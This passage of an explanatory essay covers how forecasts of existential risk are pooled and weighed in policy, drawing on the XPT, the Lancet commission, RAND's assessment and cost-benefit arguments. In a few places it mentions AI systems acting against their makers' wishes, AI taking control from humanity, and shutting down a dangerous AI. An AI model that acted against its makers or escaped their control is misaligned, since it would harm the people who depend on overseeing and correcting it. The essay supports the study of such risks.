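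Even on short-term questions, extremising can make forecasts worse. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that extremising slightly is more likely to help than to hurt. On the Metaculus questions, a power of about 1.5 improved the logarithmic score of the geometric mean from 0.41 to 0.39, but someone chose that power after seeing the outcomes. In an earlier test on slightly fewer questions, a power of 2.5 worsened the score from 0.41 to 0.43.

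For the five catastrophe forecasts, a power of 1.5 would lower the geometric mean from 4.0% to 0.9%, and a power of 2.5 would lower it to 0.04%. There are no outcomes to show which power is right.

The direction of the push is uncertain too. Suppose the two experts in the example had started at 10% instead of 50%, and each had *raised* the chance to 25%. Each would then have found 3-to-1 evidence for the event, and the right answer would be 50%. Extremising should therefore push a forecast away from where the forecasters started, which need not be 50%. If the five forecasters started from a 0.1% chance per century, which is close to the upper limit on natural extinction risk implied by humanity's survival so far, a power of 1.5 would raise their geometric mean from 4.0% to about 21%.

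Extremising also assumes that forecasters are too cautious. Tammet and colleagues consider forecasters who exaggerate the strength of their evidence. If two people with independent evidence each report odds of 81 to 1 when their evidence justifies 3 to 1, taking the square root of their pooled odds corrects the error and moves the answer towards 50%. Nobody knows whether people who give century odds are too cautious or too confident, so it is better not to extremise their forecasts.

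### Twenty forecasts that count as two

A pooled forecast is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on resolved questions, the median XPT forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It found weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but the median was not more accurate than extending the current trend.

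Part of this advantage is guaranteed. The Brier score of the mean forecast is better than the average of the individual scores by exactly the variance of the forecasts. For the five catastrophe forecasts, the improvement is 0.035 whether or not the catastrophe happens. Pooling therefore scores better on average than choosing one of the five at random, but this doesn't show that 15.2% is close to the truth.

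Beating the best individual is much harder for a combined forecast. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) examined many rounds of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional economic forecasters. The mean forecast beat every participant only 1.5% of the time, and the median 2.6%.

How much a pool gains depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If each forecaster's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the average of *N* forecasts is as precise as the average of

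N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) derives this by adding up the variances of the individual errors and the covariances between them. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many people join.

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasts count as | 200 forecasts count as | Upper limit |
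|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 200 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.45 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.45 hold about as much information as two independent ones, and adding another 180 hardly helps. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such limits on information "remarkably low".

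*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds. Asking several AI systems instead would not help much. Spiro gave 568 resolved questions to three models from different companies, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors are on century odds, because the errors are unknown, but the correlation is probably higher than on ordinary questions. According to *When is a crowd wise?* (2014), people's forecasts become more alike when they can see each other's, and the crowd can become less accurate as a result. Public figures read and quote one another, and many have read Ord's book. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who suggests a 5% risk for a newly discovered danger. Others start from that number, later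 readers defer to the apparent consensus, and 5% becomes the moderate position. If the thinker had suggested 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

A reader can partly correct for this by counting lines of reasoning instead of people. Three articles that all rely on the 2008 conference survey count as one source. Ten researchers who accept the same argument about AI count as more than one, since each has checked it, but fewer than ten.

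### Whose forecasts should count more

On ordinary questions, weighting can matter more than the choice of average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts on Metaculus improved the geometric mean's Brier score from 0.130 to 0.116, about twice the gain from replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. Weighting by recency carries over fairly well to century odds. The XPT's forecasts date from 2022 and Ord's from 2020, so both could reasonably get less weight on AI than a careful forecast made this year.

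Weighting experts by their track record is harder. The organiser gives more weight to experts whose answers to test questions in their own fields were accurate and informative. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts who had answered 580 such questions. Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment* compares performance weighting with equal weighting across 62 studies and concludes that performance weighting works better.

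The method relies on test questions that resemble the real one. An engineer who can predict how one dam will behave can probably say something useful about another. The closest available test for century odds is a set of short-term questions, and XPT participants' accuracy on those had almost no correlation with their odds for 2100. Weighting participants by that record would therefore favour neither high nor low odds.

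That leaves expertise, but people who find a danger convincing are more likely to make a career of studying it. Suppose 10% of the people who look into a risk put its probability at 20%, the rest put it at 0.1%, and the worried people are 20 times as likely to enter the field. About 69% of specialists will then be worried, and the field's median estimate will be 20%, even if nobody learned anything after joining.

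Specialists may still be right, and they may have joined the field because they understood the arguments better than people who dismissed them quickly. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A better test would recruit informed people with no view on the danger, pay them to study it for several months and then ask for their odds.

If no good weights are available, a reasonable default is to give equal weight to each separate line of reasoning, rather than to each person who has published a number. A reader can still leave out forecasts that don't define the event or are internally inconsistent. A reader can also check how much the weights affect the mean. Doubling the weight of the person who said 50% raises it from 15.2% to 21%, while doubling the weight of the person who said 0.1% lowers it to 12.7%.

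### When to leave the forecasts apart

A single number can mislead when forecasters belong to distinct camps. Suppose three colleagues of the person who said 50% join the five forecasters and give the same answer. The median jumps from 5% to 35%, and the mean rises from 15.2% to 28%. Both rise because one camp now has more members in the group, even though nobody has learned anything about the danger.

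The XPT had camps of this kind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither camp materially changed the other's views. A median of all 117 forecasts of extinction from AI would mostly reflect that the institute had recruited three times as many superforecasters as AI experts.

Analysts in other fields have faced the same problem. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found large differences between experts and suggested that they might reflect different schools of thought. It recommends running the analysis separately with each expert's judgements to see how the result changes, which may be better than averaging the judgements. If a policy looks worthwhile at both 1% and 6%, nobody needs to decide which group is right. If it looks worthwhile only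 at 6%, the decision depends on which group is right, and an average would hide that disagreement.

A single number is more useful when the forecasts cluster around one value or when a calculation requires a single input. Even then, readers need to know which average it is, how many people gave forecasts and how far apart those forecasts were. For extinction by 2100, an honest summary of the XPT would give both groups' medians and the range of the middle 90% of individual forecasts, which ran from about one in 100,000 to about one in two, excluding zeros.

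## How much weight a decision should give to odds that cannot be scored

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a list of 17 threats to health this century, and it had to place threats that might kill everyone on that list. For AI, it relied on the XPT. According to Anderson, the commission reported that superforecasters put the odds of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4%, and AI specialists put them at 3%.

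The commission measured most threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. It modelled good and bad futures for each threat and treated the gap between them as the loss that policy could prevent. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that obesity came first, with 23.1 billion DALYs. Fifteen threats passed a threshold of one billion DALYs, about twice the toll of Covid-19.

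These models suit obesity better than war. The commission's co-chair Christopher Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which leads the main international study of disease burdens. That study's forecast to 2050, *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, acknowledged that its models of wars and natural disasters needed improvement. It cited an estimate, based on past outbreaks, that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 has a 2–3% chance of occurring each year, but there is no comparable record from which to estimate the odds of extinction.

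The commission therefore put two threats in a separate tier for "extinction potential": nuclear war followed by famine, and malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. The odds helped to justify this tier. At the launch, Natalia Kanem, the other co-chair, described the risk only as "non-zero". The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because it considered them too unlikely before 2100. It also left out mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because nobody has made any and it was too early to quantify the danger. Nobody can calculate the danger from malicious AI either, but forecasters had already published numbers for it.

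XPT participants estimated the risk of extinction caused by AI in any way, including by systems that act against their makers' wishes, so 0.4% and 3% are upper limits on the risk from malicious use.

What would have happened if the commission had put AI on the same scale as obesity? If extinction cost eight billion people 40 healthy years each, the loss would be 320 billion DALYs. Multiplying by the odds gives 1.3 billion at 0.4% and 9.6 billion at 3%, so AI would pass the threshold either way. But the threshold applies to losses that policy can prevent. If policy could remove only a tenth of the risk, AI would miss the threshold at both figures. (Kanem said at the launch that all 17 threats were measured in billions of DALYs, though Dockrill applies the threshold only to the other 15.)

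### RAND's assessment for the US government

A 2022 law required the US government to assess catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes its definition of existential risk, which covers only human extinction. The law asked for probabilities where they were feasible and credible. The research organisation RAND did the work, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, found that the evidence varied enormously:

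| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and telescopes |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but an incomplete record |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to more than 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
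| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues described how each disaster might unfold and where someone could intervene, rather than making probabilities their main result. For new or poorly understood risks, they would have low confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that putting such different dangers on one scale would hide more than it revealed.

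They did cite surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in 2016 and 2022 and at 2% in 2019. They also cited a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, which apparently comes from the XPT's experts. They treated these figures as evidence of what the AI community believed and adopted none of them.

But they still judged the risk. They found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years, and called the likelihood over a century unknowable. An official could easily read the first statement as a low probability, although Willis and colleagues warn elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not make the event unlikely. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom". People who decline to give a probability still rank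 the dangers in words, which are harder to dispute than a number.

### Multiplying the odds by the loss

The usual method in cost-benefit analysis is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. This means that people will typically pay about $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, not that anyone would pay $10 million to stay alive. At $10 million for each of 330 million Americans, human extinction would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, without counting foreigners or future generations.

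In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that this standard method already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Some philosophers would go further and count everyone who might live over the next million years. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot adopt that argument, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

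The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national output a year on reducing the risk from AI could be justified, even without counting any benefit to future generations.

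The $10 million figure is estimated from small risks, so it is most reliable for policies that change the risk slightly. For larger risks, it implies amounts that few people could pay, such as $300,000 to remove a 3% chance of death.

Another problem is that multiplying probabilities by losses and picking the largest result tends to select the largest overestimates. Suppose a funder compares 20 equally good projects, and the estimates of their benefits are typically wrong by a factor of ten in one direction or the other. The project that looks best will, on average, look about 70 times as good as it is.

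### Moving the number towards a baseline

Karnofsky proposed a correction for this in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. The essay concerned the benefits of charities, but the same reasoning can apply to probabilities. Start with a baseline, meaning what you would have believed before seeing the estimate. Then treat the estimate as a measurement that contains some error, and move from the baseline towards it by a fraction

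w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *τ* measures how far the truth typically lies from the baseline, and *σ* how far the estimate typically lies from the truth. If they are equal, the answer is halfway between the baseline and the estimate. If *σ* is three times *τ*, the answer moves only a tenth of the way from the baseline to the estimate. Statisticians call this pull toward the baseline shrinkage.

When century odds are averaged with a baseline, the result depends on the scale used. Suppose the odds are Ord's one in six and the baseline is 0.1%, which is close to the upper limit on natural extinction risk implied by humanity's long survival. The midpoint is 8.4% if you average the probabilities, but 1.4% if you average the logarithms of the odds.

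The choice of baseline can matter even more:

| Baseline for the century | Halfway to one in six, averaging probabilities | Halfway to one in six, averaging log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 8.3% | 0.45% |
| 1 in a million | 8.3% | 0.045% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense if Ord's reasoning is either sound or worthless, with an even chance of each. Averaging log-odds makes sense if his figure is a noisy measurement, as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Most doubts about century odds seem to combine both kinds of uncertainty.

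Even on the second view, 1.4% is only a central estimate. Suppose a planner thinks 0.1%, 1.4% and 16.7% are equally likely to be the right figure. The probability to use in a decision is their average, 6.1%. A planner who shrinks the log-odds but ignores the remaining uncertainty will underestimate the risk.

The method gives no rule for choosing the baseline. Humanity's survival record suggests a low one, but only for natural dangers. The long history of failed prophecies also suggests a low one, although nobody could have recorded a correct prophecy of extinction. The baseline would be much higher if it were based on what happened to other species when a more capable competitor arrived. Choosing among these baselines largely repeats the original disagreement about the risk.

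Moving Ord's number back towards a low baseline would also count that baseline twice if he had already started from it and raised it after considering the arguments. Shrinking his number is justified only to the extent that he gave those arguments too much weight.

If shrinkage is meant to correct for unreliability, it should raise very low estimates as well as lower alarming ones. For example, moving Fodor's 0.0005% estimate for extinction from AI halfway to 0.1% in log-odds would raise it to about 0.007%.

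Discounting a forecast for unreliability, or shrinkage, changes the probability because the evidence is weak, whereas discounting for time reduces the value of a loss because it is far away, however good the evidence. At 2% a year, a loss in 2100 counts for about 23% of the same loss today. If a planner who distrusts long-range forecasts used 4% instead, that weight would fall to about 5%. The higher rate would apply even to an asteroid impact that astronomers had calculated precisely for 2100, while a wild guess about next year would lose only another 2% of its weight.

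### Leaving the number out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use these probabilities at all. They made the case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. (The Narayanan who co-wrote RAND's assessment is Anu Narayanan, a different person.)

They first argue that a government that restricts what people may do should give them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's number is not a reason by itself. If two people announced that aliens would probably land within ten years, officials would ask for their evidence before doing anything.

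It is fair to demand reasons for restricting a technology, but the people it may harm are also owed reasons for allowing it. Regulators already require the makers of medicines and nuclear reactors to provide evidence of safety before exposing the public to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how someone could justify a probability. An insurer can use records of similar cases, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI and no clearly similar class of events. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and people will respond.

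Both points seem right, but they largely apply to nuclear war too, and governments plan for that anyway. Missing records and theories are a reason to accept a wider range of probabilities, but they don't show that the true risk is at the bottom of the range.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as little more than feelings expressed in numbers. Forecasters disagree by orders of magnitude, and nobody can check whether they estimate rare disasters well. The XPT's results support this part of the argument, since forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with the odds they gave for 2100. But some decisions need only a rough probability, and a forecaster who cannot distinguish 1% from 3% may still have good reasons to reject odds of one in a million.

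They also suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. This selection effect is real, but forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, and some of the lowest estimates may reflect little thought about the subject. It is therefore unclear whether the numbers are too high or too low overall.

A common reply to the whole argument is that doing nothing also assumes a probability, even if no one writes it down. A government that accepts the $10 million figure but refuses to spend $1 billion on a safety programme is acting as if the programme would lower the chance of extinction by less than one in 3.3 million.

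The reply is weaker than it sounds. The government may have refused because it doubts that the programme would work, so its refusal doesn't show what it thinks the odds of extinction are. If officials agree that a cheap measure would remove much of the risk and still refuse to pay for it, their refusal does imply very low odds.

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend acting. They favour policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. That is good advice where such policies exist, but some precautions, such as an emergency system for shutting down a dangerous AI, are useful only if the danger is real. Anyone deciding whether to build such a system has to judge whether the danger is likely enough to justify the cost.

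Their argument is most convincing against burdensome restrictions that rely on one published number, and less convincing against easy precautions, because many of those would be worth taking even if the number were badly wrong.

### A break-even test

A planner can check how wrong the number could be by working backwards from the cost. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by one hundredth of itself, so that a 3% risk would fall to 2.97%. With a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, the programme pays for itself if the original risk *p* satisfies

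p × 0.01 × $3.3 quadrillion > $1 billion

which means that *p* must be above about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000. The published odds of extinction from AI can then be compared with that figure:

| Estimate | Odds | Expected benefit of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts | 3% | $990 billion |
| XPT superforecasters | 0.4% | $132 billion |
| Fodor | 0.0005% | $165 million |
| Public, answering as "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | $1.1 million |

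The superforecasters and the experts should both support the programme, although their odds differ more than sevenfold. Fodor should oppose it.

It matters more whether the programme would really cut the risk by a hundredth. It would still be worth the money if it cut a 0.4% risk by only one part in 13,000, or a 3% risk by one part in 99,000. But nobody has a record of programmes that prevented extinction. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which Karnofsky co-founded, acknowledged that it did not have a strong understanding of how extra money would reduce global catastrophic risks, or of the track record of organisations in the field.

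A programme could also make things worse. Research on dangerous viruses might help prevent a pandemic or start one, and research on AI safety might make AI systems more useful and speed up their development. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the programme cuts the risk by a hundredth and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected cut is then a fifth as large, and the break-even risk rises to about 0.015%. If harm is more likely than benefit, higher odds of catastrophe make the programme a worse idea. A planner should usually spend more time on whether the programme would help or harm than on whether the odds are 0.4% or 3%.

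### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

At the break-even point, the programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in 3.3 million. On average, this saves 100 American lives for $1 billion, the same as a road-safety programme that would almost certainly prevent about 100 deaths at the same cost. But the first programme will almost certainly save nobody, so some people reasonably object to treating the two as equal.

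The objection is much stronger when the loss includes future generations. Bostrom has estimated that at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future. Valuing each life at $10 million would justify spending $1 billion to lower the chance of extinction by one in 100 trillion. No evidence could distinguish an effect that small from zero, or from an equally small increase in the risk. Anyone who wanted money for a project could claim it had such an effect, and by this calculation the government should pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

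One solution is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But this rule would reject a thousand programmes that each lowered the risk by one in 3.3 million, even though together they would lower it by about one in 3,300. It would also let a company avoid scrutiny by dividing a large risk into many small ones. Counting only people alive now, as Shulman and Thornley do, limits the problem without a threshold, because the possible loss is then large but not astronomical. Shrinkage also helps if claims of enormous benefits tend to contain larger errors.

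The disputed odds are not tiny. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1%, which lies between the superforecasters' odds and the experts'. Governments and drivers spend heavily to reduce the risk of road deaths.

### When the odds decide the matter

The difference between 0.4% and 3% can be decisive when a precaution is expensive. Halting a technology means giving up its benefits, and Willis and colleagues advise weighing the harm from AI against those benefits. (Asteroids have no benefits to give up.)

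Suppose a technology would permanently multiply everyone's spending by *k* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. People value a year of life at six times what they now spend in a year, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount to their wellbeing. They should be indifferent between using the technology and halting it when

(1 − δ)(6 + ln k) = 6

so δ = ln k / (6 + ln k). This is a simplified version of the reasoning in another paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). The last column of the table assumes that extra money loses its value faster, with γ = 2 in the notation used for interest rates instead of γ = 1.

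| Effect on everyone's spending | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Rises by 10% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Rises without limit | 100% | 14% |

The gap between the superforecasters' 0.4% and the experts' 3% affects the decision only when the highest risk worth accepting for the technology's benefits lies between those estimates. If the technology would make people 10% richer, someone who accepts the lower estimate should use it, and someone who accepts the higher one should halt it. If it would make them 2% richer, both should halt it. If it would double their spending, both should use it, though someone who puts the risk at 25% should not.

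The calculation assumes that people care only about themselves. Counting future generations would lower the acceptable risk, perhaps to almost nothing. Medical benefits would raise it because, as Jones points out, extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. The calculation also assumes that a halt removes the whole risk. If other countries continued and half the risk remained, a halt would be worth it only if the odds of catastrophe were roughly twice as high.

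### Choosing with a range

When estimates of 0.4% and 3% lead to different decisions and nobody can say which is right, a planner can keep both and use a rule that doesn't require a single probability. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 100 points and the technology's benefits as a gain of 1.5. Safeguards would halve the risk and subtract 0.1 points.

| Policy | Result if the risk is 0.4% | Result if the risk is 3% | Largest regret |
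|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without safeguards | +1.1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Continue with safeguards | +1.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available at the same risk.

A strict precautionary rule means choosing the policy with the best result in the worst case. Here that is a halt, which gives up 1.2 points if the risk is low to gain 0.1 if it is high. The rule also lets whoever states the highest odds determine the decision, even if they have no good argument for them. It may not give a clear answer, because a halt could also lead to disaster, for example if the technology would have stopped a pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because all of them carry risks.

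Another rule is to adopt a precaution only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range. Safeguards pass this test because they are better than continuing without them at both 0.4% and 3%, while a halt fails. However, this rule gives the least worried forecaster a veto. At Fodor's 0.0005%, the safeguards would cost more than they saved, so adding that estimate to the range would block them.

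The planner could instead choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which favours safeguards by a wide margin. This rule avoids giving up a lot to gain a little, but it too depends on the most extreme forecasts. If a forecaster who puts the risk at 10% joins the panel, the largest regret for safeguards rises to 3.6 points, and the rule favours a halt instead. Adding a policy to the table can also change which existing policy the rule favours, even if nobody would choose the new one.

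Willis and colleagues prefer to improve the options by testing each plan against many possible futures, finding where it fails and revising it until it manages the risks as well as possible. This often produces better plans than arguing about the odds, but it takes time and skilled staff. A plan that performs acceptably in every future may also be far from the best in the most likely one. The planner must still decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which is a judgement about probability even without a number attached.

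Every rule still requires the planner to decide which estimates belong in the range. A planner who can do that can usually also give the estimates rough weights and choose the policy with the best average result. With equal weights, continuing without safeguards scores −0.2, safeguards score +0.55 and a halt scores 0. Safeguards remain the best choice unless the weight on the 3% estimate exceeds about 92%.

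The same table can also show the value of finding out who is right. GCRI's *Risk & Decision Analysis* describes a 2017 paper by Anthony Barrett that uses this approach to value research on global catastrophic risks. If the only choices were to halt or to continue without safeguards, a planner with equal weights would halt and score 0. Knowing the true risk in advance would raise the average score to 0.55, more than a third of the technology's full benefits. With safeguards available, the same knowledge would add only 0.05. Developing a good safeguard would therefore gain as much as settling the dispute about the odds, and it would make that dispute matter much less to the decision.
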